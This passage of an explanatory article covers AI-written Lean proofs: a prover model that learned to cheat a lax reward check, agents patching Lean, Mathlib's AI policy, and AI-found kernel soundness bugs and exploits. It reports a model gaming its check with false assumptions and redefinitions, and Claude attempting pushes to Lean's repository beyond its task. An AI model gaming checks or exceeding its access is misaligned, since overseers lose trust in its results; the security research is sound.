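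More direct evidence comes from LongCat-Flash-Prover, a 560-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Meituan. Around the 80th step of its training, the share of accepted proofs suddenly jumped. The check required only that the code compile and that the target theorem's statement stay the same. The model could change everything around the statement, and it had learned to cheat, for example by redefining concepts or adding false assumptions.

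Wang and colleagues wrote a stricter check and resumed training from step 80. They then compared a model from the faulty run with one from the repaired run on 1,024 training problems:

| Requirement | Faulty reward, step 100 | Repaired reward, step 96 |
|---|---|---|
| The code compiles | 97.9% | 69.8% |
| The target statement is also unchanged | 97.6% | 68.6% |
| The code also contains no forbidden constructs | 27.9% | 48.7% |

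The first model looked almost perfect by the original standard, but the stricter check rejected 71% of the proofs that met it. The second model looked worse by the original standard but produced far more acceptable proofs. The stricter check still rejected 29% of its apparent successes, perhaps because training had resumed from a model that already cheated.

The stricter check searches the text of a proof for nine patterns of cheating. These include added macros and notation, so the check probably rejects some legitimate proofs too. Training with this check does little to encourage a model to write its own tactics, one of the abilities de Moura hopes for. Comparing compiled statements would allow harmless extensions, but it takes longer.

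Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend the strictest possible checks during training. These need not add much time, because only proofs that pass a quick check need the slow one. *LeanTree* (2025), a tool for proof search, bans `apply?` by default. This closes one loophole, but a participant in Rute's thread warned that the next exploit may also get past the axiom list.

### Agents that patch Lean

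Lean's developers have a reason to let AI change more than tactics. After ten Claude agents built the Radix language, de Moura found their feedback on Lean more precise and systematic than that of human users. He listed improvements that would help AI, including structured error messages that link to the documentation, faster startup, and a display of details that Lean normally hides.

He then proposed an experiment with two teams of agents. One would build a difficult project and report any obstacles, and the other would patch Lean to remove them. People would design and steer the work.

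None of the improvements on his list requires a change to the kernel. The display needs the most care, because people rely on it to read statements. The greater risk is that agents will report a necessary rule as an obstacle. For example, Lean's requirement that functions terminate often causes agents extra work. But if Lean's logic allowed a function on the natural numbers defined by f(n) = f(n) + 1, which never terminates, subtracting f(n) from both sides would prove that 0 = 1.

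The second team may miss such a mistake if it runs on the same model as the first. De Moura gave the ten Radix agents different specialties, such as memory safety and edge cases, but all ten ran on Claude. Giving agents different roles makes them check different things, but it doesn't remove the errors they share. A reviewer running on another company's model would be more independent, and a human should also review changes to the trusted base.

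During the Radix project, Claude tried to push changes to Lean's own repository. The push failed because de Moura, Lean's chief architect, had given the agents an access token that worked only for the Radix repository. An unrestricted token from him could well have let the changes through. He doesn't say what the changes were. Claude may have confused the two repositories, but restricting access works even when an agent misunderstands its instructions.

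The best-measured gains so far have come from tools outside the trusted base. The interface Claude wrote for Rocq made proofs cheaper without changing the kernel, so developers can get much of the benefit of AI-written tools at low risk.

Adapting Lean to AI can also make it worse for people. After the DeepSeek discovery, a user suggested that `apply?` should no longer fill a gap it cannot close. Patrick Massot objected to making Lean "less nice to use for humans for the sake of agents" and suggested an option that agents could turn on. The user replied that the change would help people too. Options are a reasonable compromise when the two groups' needs do differ, although each one adds code to maintain.

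Private tactics and notation cause similar problems. Windham asked in 2023 whether custom syntax would make Lean code harder for language models to understand. Models now handle unfamiliar definitions much better, but a person who opens a file with dozens of private tactics still has to learn what they do, and somebody has to repair them when Lean changes. This matters if, as de Moura expects, AI comes to write Lean code and people mostly read and audit it.

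### Library rules on AI contributions

Mathlib allows contributors to use AI. In *How to contribute to mathlib*, the Lean community asks them to name the tools they used and explain how they used them, because AI makes different mistakes from people and reviewers need to know what to look for. Contributors must understand everything the AI wrote and be able to vouch for all the code they submit.

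The guide also says that, as of March 2026, AI-written code fell far short of Mathlib's standards for generality, maintainability and fit with the rest of the library. Meeting those standards requires understanding Lean and writing it by hand. Someone who submits AI-written code without learning Lean takes up more of the maintainers' effort than the contribution is worth. Models have improved since March, but Claude's own list of what would keep the Fermat proof out of Mathlib suggests that AI-written code was still well below those standards at the end of the summer.

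Automated tests confirm that a contribution compiles and contains no `sorry`, and a human maintainer always gives final approval. Some small changes need especially careful review. Under the guide, a proposal does not count as easy if it changes an existing definition or statement, adds a definition, or adds an instance or a `simp` lemma without a close precedent. The `simp` tactic applies these lemmas automatically, so one bad lemma can slow down or break proofs throughout the library.

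Reviewers' time is already scarce. According to the guide, Mathlib had just under 2,000 open proposals in September 2025. thequantummilkman's *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance* says the number has been rising, partly because of AI coding tools. The guide suggests that projects that want to move quickly set up their own repositories and import Mathlib.

Other projects face the same problem. *Request for comment* describes a draft policy for the proof manager of TLA+, a language for specifying systems. The policy would allow AI help with code, hold that code to the usual standards, and require people to conduct all design discussions.

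Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin have proposed a separate library, called "merely true", for AI-written results. As thequantummilkman describes it, the library would not require code to be general, documented or free of duplication. Software could then do most of the reviewing, although people would still have to check the definitions. Such a library suits theorems much better than extensions, because a badly chosen notation or `simp` lemma can cause problems in every file that imports it, even if all the theorems are true.

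## Tests of the provers themselves by AI

A kernel is a program, so it can have bugs. In 2026 people began asking AI models to look for them. Tristan Stérin had Claude Opus 4.6 search Rocq's kernel and found seven soundness bugs, whereas people had previously found about one a year. Experts have studied that kernel for decades, so they had probably missed some of the seven for years.

In July, Patrick Hulin found a soundness bug in Lean with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. A finished definition must not contain free variables, names that mean something only inside an unfinished proof. Lean's kernel enforced this rule for ordinary definitions and theorems but not for "opaque" definitions, which later proofs cannot unfold. A malicious metaprogram could use this gap to make the kernel accept any statement as a theorem.

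Lean's developers fixed the bug in a point release and, with some reason, played it down in the release notes, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)*. To exploit the bug, a metaprogram has to run in the same process as the kernel, where a hostile program already has cruder ways to cheat. Anyone who checked proofs with comparator was not affected.

### Rechecking a proof in a clean process

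Comparator is safe from such attacks because the submitted code never runs in the same process as the kernel that makes the final check. After building a submission in its sandbox, comparator exports every definition, statement and proof term to a text file. A separate process reads this file, compares it with the trusted statement, and passes the proof terms to one or more kernels.

The exported file contains only data, while Lean's compiled files can contain code that runs when someone loads them. The exported file is hardly meant for people to read. In the discussion Breitner (2026) opened in *Lean Kernel Arena*, a participant counted 572 lines for the exported proof that n + (m + 1) equals (n + m) + 1, including the definitions it needs.

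Because the format is simple and public, other people can write kernels for it. Chris Bailey wrote nanoda in Rust. Mario Carneiro leads work on lean4lean, a kernel written in Lean so that people can prove theorems about it. *Lean4Lean* (2026) reports that the kernel can recheck all of Mathlib and runs 20% to 50% slower than the official one. The proof of its correctness is incomplete, but the project has exposed one soundness bug.

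Exporting a proof protects against a metaprogram that tampers with a running kernel, but not against a proof term that the kernel itself wrongly accepts. Someone published such a term three days after Hulin's fix.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and otherwise triple it and add 1. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Mathematicians had tried to prove the conjecture for nearly a century. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published Lean code, produced with AI assistance, that proved the opposite. The code contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and a week-old copy of nanoda accepted it.

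According to a comment in *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, the false proof was a cheeky part of the launch of Kumar's company, which uses a competing checker called Candle that Kumar helped to write and prove correct. On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of `False` and reported it as issue 14576. Lean's developers had a fix an hour later and released version 4.32.2 the same day.

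The fault was in the kernel's support for nested inductive types. An inductive type is a type defined by listing the ways to build its elements, and it is nested if it refers to itself inside another type:

```lean
inductive Tree where
  | node : Nat → List Tree → Tree
```

A tree here consists of a number and a list of smaller trees. To work out how recursion on trees should behave, the kernel generates and checks a helper type, a special kind of list for trees. Some types take a parameter that none of their fields use. The kernel left such a parameter out of the helper type, so it never checked what the user had supplied for it. A user could therefore supply an expression that made no sense and later use it to prove anything.

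This could not happen by accident in an ordinary Lean file, because the elaborator checks the parameter and would reject the bad declaration. An attacker has to write a metaprogram that passes the declaration directly to the kernel. The declaration then survives the export, so the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* warns that the bug works even against comparator.

nanoda did check the neglected parameter. It had an unrelated bug, which Jeremy Chen had reported and Bailey had fixed a week before Gopinathan's report. When an expression extracts a field from a structure, it names the type of the structure, and the old nanoda did not verify that name. Kumar's proof put an expression with this defect exactly where Lean's kernel never looked. One kernel skipped the expression and the other read it and approved it.

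Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested that several people found bugs at once because models strong enough to find them had recently become available.

### OpenAI's search

Daniel Selsam at OpenAI then used the company's internal models to find three more ways to prove `False` in Lean. Its developers fixed all three in version 4.33.1 on August 21.

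The subtlest fault was in a cache. To check a proof, the kernel must often decide whether two expressions are equal by definition. Its test fails to confirm some pairs that are equal, so it can confirm that A equals B and that B equals C, but not that A equals C. To save time, the kernel grouped expressions it had found equal and then answered yes for any two members of a group. These answers were correct, but the answer for A and C now depended on which comparisons the kernel had made earlier. With a crafted input, this made the kernel generate a recursion rule that did not fit the rule's own type, which made it possible to prove `False`. An OpenAI agent later built two different exploits from the same fault.

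Another bug was in the kernel's safeguard against extracting data from proofs. Lean needs this safeguard because it treats all proofs of a proposition as equal. For example, one proof that there is a number that is at least 2 might use 2 as its example, and another might use 3. If a program could read the example out of the proof, 2 would equal 3, because the two proofs count as equal. The kernel prevents this by testing whether an expression is a proposition. For one kind of malformed expression, the test returned "no" when the kernel should have rejected the expression, so the kernel did not apply the safeguard.

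The remaining bug was in Lean's runtime, on which the official kernel runs. The runtime counts how many places use each object, so that it can free the object when nothing uses it. The count had 32 bits, and on a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory an attacker could make it overflow. Lean then reused memory that the kernel still needed, and the attacker could use this to prove `False`. Claude had exposed a different overflow in this runtime in April, while fuzzing the verified version of zlib.

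The same release also dealt with a dependency outside Lean's kernel. The kernel relies on GMP, a widely used C library, for arithmetic on very large numbers. Old versions of GMP make mistakes in rare cases, and some official Linux releases of Lean had used one of these versions. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)*, Lean now requires a newer version and by default does not compute numbers that take up more than 128 MB.

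### A string function with two meanings

Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a bug outside Lean's kernel. The security firm was trying out a code-review skill with GPT-5.6 when it found a problem in a low-level function that cuts a piece out of a string. Lean has two versions of this function, a definition for proofs and faster compiled code for programs. For some extremely large inputs, the two versions returned different strings.

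The firm could thus prove one result by ordinary evaluation and a different one with `native_decide`, which relies on the compiled version. The two results contradict each other, so Fermat's Last Theorem can be proved from them in a few lines, and Lean shows its blue check marks beside the proof. The kernel worked correctly. The proof's axiom list includes an extra axiom, and comparator rejects the proof unless somebody has explicitly allowed that axiom.

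The function could also read memory that Lean had already freed. A Lean developer proposed a fix for this about 90 minutes after the report, and it was merged within three hours of the report. Fixing the disagreement between the two versions took five days. Both fixes were released in Lean 4.34.0.

Mathematicians can avoid the problem by not using `native_decide`. It is harder to avoid for people who verify software, because their programs run the compiled version. A theorem about a program that uses this function could be valid while the program returned a different result from the one proved, although only on inputs that a normal program would never produce.

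### Did independent kernels help?

De Moura has long argued that several independently written kernels are safer than one, because disagreements between them expose bugs that a single kernel would not reveal. The Collatz case looks like a counterexample, but in his *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* he replies that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the false proof needed two distinct bugs in two implementations. He adds that users who depend on such checks need current versions of both programs.

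The reply is correct that an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the disproof. But a copy eight days out of date would have accepted this disproof of the Collatz conjecture, even for a user who did everything right, and few people update a checker every week.

The case also shows that a second kernel protects much better against honest mistakes than against attackers. If each of two kernels wrongly accepts one faulty proof in a million, and their bugs are unrelated, an honest mistake will get past both about once in a trillion tries. An attacker, however, looks for a hole in each kernel and then builds one proof that goes through both. The second kernel therefore adds roughly the work of finding one more bug and combining the exploits. The extra protection is still worth having, but it makes an attack far less than a million times harder, and AI keeps making bugs easier to find.

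Selsam's results are harder on the argument than Kumar's. nanoda accepted the false proof based on the test for propositions, and this time no second bug was necessary: two kernels in different languages, by different people, contained the same mistake. Here is how a separate check would have fared against each fault:

| Fault | Found by | Would a separate check have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| Free variables in opaque definitions | Hulin, GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes, comparator was never affected |
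| Unchecked parameter (Collatz) | Kumar, with AI help | Yes with a current nanoda, no with a week-old one |
| Cached comparisons | Selsam, OpenAI's internal models | Yes, nanoda rejects both exploits |
| Test for propositions | Selsam, OpenAI's internal models | Not with nanoda; probably with lean4lean |
| Overflowing counter | Selsam, OpenAI's internal models | Yes, with a kernel that doesn't use Lean's runtime |
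| String function | Trail of Bits, GPT-5.6 | Yes, the axiom list is enough |

A kernel's ancestry is a poor guide to which bugs it has, so running both lean4lean and nanoda is better than choosing the one that looks more independent. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* notes that lean4lean derives from the C++ kernel and probably shares some of its bugs. It did have the Collatz bug, because its treatment of inductive types is a port of the official one. But Lean's developers believe that it did not have the bug in the test for propositions, which nanoda had.

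Lean's advice has changed accordingly. According to Reservoir's *Comparator*, nanoda used to be an optional extra for Comparator that users had to compile themselves. Lean now comes with five kernels, and The Lean Language Reference recommends the `--paranoid` option, which runs several of them, whenever a proof might be malicious. Two of the five, con-leche and con-ron, are verified programs, which makes errors in their code much less likely. This verification does not prove that Lean's logic is consistent, however, and a verified kernel still depends on the compiler that builds it and the computer that runs it.

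### A public contest for kernels

Breitner launched the Lean Kernel Arena, a public test of kernels, in January 2026. By late February it included five kernels, one of them a simplified kernel of his own, and the tests had led to fixes in nanoda and lean4lean. By late November it listed 36 entries, including kernels in COBOL, Fortran and the typesetting language TeX, though several entries are variants of one another. Each kernel has to reject 97 invalid proofs and accept 150 valid ones, and the heaviest penalty is for accepting an invalid proof.

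Eleven entries, including Lean's official kernel, got everything right. Nine accepted at least one invalid proof. Six of the nine accepted the same invalid proof, which combines nested types with the rule that all proofs of a proposition are equal. These six include two pairs of variants, so about four projects made this error. This is direct evidence that kernels tend to fail in the same difficult places, even when one isn't copied from another.

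A second reason for shared errors is that Lean's rules have no complete official specification. Breitner pointed out in February that it was unclear what an external checker should do in odd cases, beyond behaving like the official kernel. Anyone writing a new kernel will therefore study an existing one and may copy its mistakes. The arena accepts either answer on some tests, and good kernels disagree on many of them.

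The results also show weaknesses in the extra kernels. lean4lean accepted no invalid proofs but rejected seven valid ones, including a large proof about the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations. The verified kernels also accepted no invalid proofs but declined some tests, including the proofs about Amazon's Cedar language. nanoda rejected all 97 invalid proofs, but according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"*, the test counts any failure of the program, such as a crash, as a rejection.

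False alarms like lean4lean's are the safer kind of error, but somebody has to investigate them. Speed is no longer an obstacle, since the official kernel takes about 34 minutes of processor time to recheck Mathlib, nanoda takes 16, and the fastest entry takes 63 seconds.

### Has a real theorem fallen?

None of the release notes mentions a theorem that people relied on and had to withdraw. There is also evidence that Mathlib was unaffected. In the arena, version 4.35.0 of the official kernel, which contains all these fixes, accepted the whole library, as did 24 other entries. The repaired kernel would have rejected any proof that depended on one of the bugs.

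The bugs did no damage, which is unsurprising because an honest author would almost never run into them. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)*, all three of Selsam's bugs require a deliberately constructed input and matter only to people who check proofs from an untrusted source. Most of Mathlib also predates AI systems that could have constructed such an input.

However, AI now produces untrusted proofs in bulk. The Fermat agents finished on August 17, four days before the fix for a bug that let invalid proofs past both Lean's kernel and nanoda. The agents are extremely unlikely to have stumbled on the bug, and Fermat's Last Theorem was already known to be true, but a new result would lack that assurance. The Riemann proof was less exposed to such bugs because it appeared after these fixes and Rubinstein ran its compact edition through six kernels.

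People who have verified their own software in private can get the same assurance by rebuilding the project with a current version of Lean.

### How many bugs are left

In the 30 days up to August 21, Lean's developers fixed eight faults that they describe as soundness bugs, soundness issues or routes to `False`. AI helped to find at least five of them. The developers found some of the eight themselves, after the Collatz affair led them to go through the neighboring code. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* lists twelve kernel changes. Five of these fix soundness bugs, only two of which affected users of comparator.

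A high rate of discovery can mean that a kernel has many bugs or that people have started looking harder. Checking whether separate searches find the same bugs helps distinguish the two. If two people each find ten bugs and five are on both lists, there are probably about twenty in all. If the lists don't overlap, there are likely to be many more. Hulin, Kumar and Selsam all reported different bugs, but this is weak evidence that many more remain, because the developers kept fixing bugs between searches and the later searchers could hardly have found the earlier ones. A fair estimate would need several teams, using different models, to search the same version. Nobody has published such a test for Lean or Rocq.

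Several of the bugs involve inductive types, for which Lean's kernel has to generate new rules every time somebody defines one. Isabelle keeps this work out of its kernel and builds such types from simpler principles. Lawrence Paulson, Isabelle's original developer, discusses this difference in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, written after the Collatz affair. He doesn't gloat, since people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too. Breitner has written a checker that moves Lean partway toward Isabelle's approach by translating inductive types into simpler ones. It catches both of the exploits based on the cache. Lean's official kernel now also checks the rules it generates.

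Two specialists, Max and Thomas, have bet $256 on whether somebody will publish a flawed AI-generated Lean proof of a notable result within a year. Max bets that somebody will. To count, the proof must pass comparator, and experienced Lean users must need at least 48 hours to find the flaw, which could come from a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong statement. Both expect AI to find more soundness bugs and some models to cheat. Max also wonders whether OpenAI's models found some of their exploits while cheating in training, but Lean's notes attribute the three bugs to "AI adversarial testing", which suggests a deliberate search.

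Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean metaprograms for a living, bets against Max because such tricks are brittle. Kumar's bad declaration causes an error when someone writes it out as ordinary Lean source, and people can run that test automatically on every declaration in an exported proof. Everyone who reviewed the Collatz code, including Claude, could tell that it was a cheat, but that repository was small. Thomas worries most about a short exploit buried in a proof the size of the largest AI-written ones.
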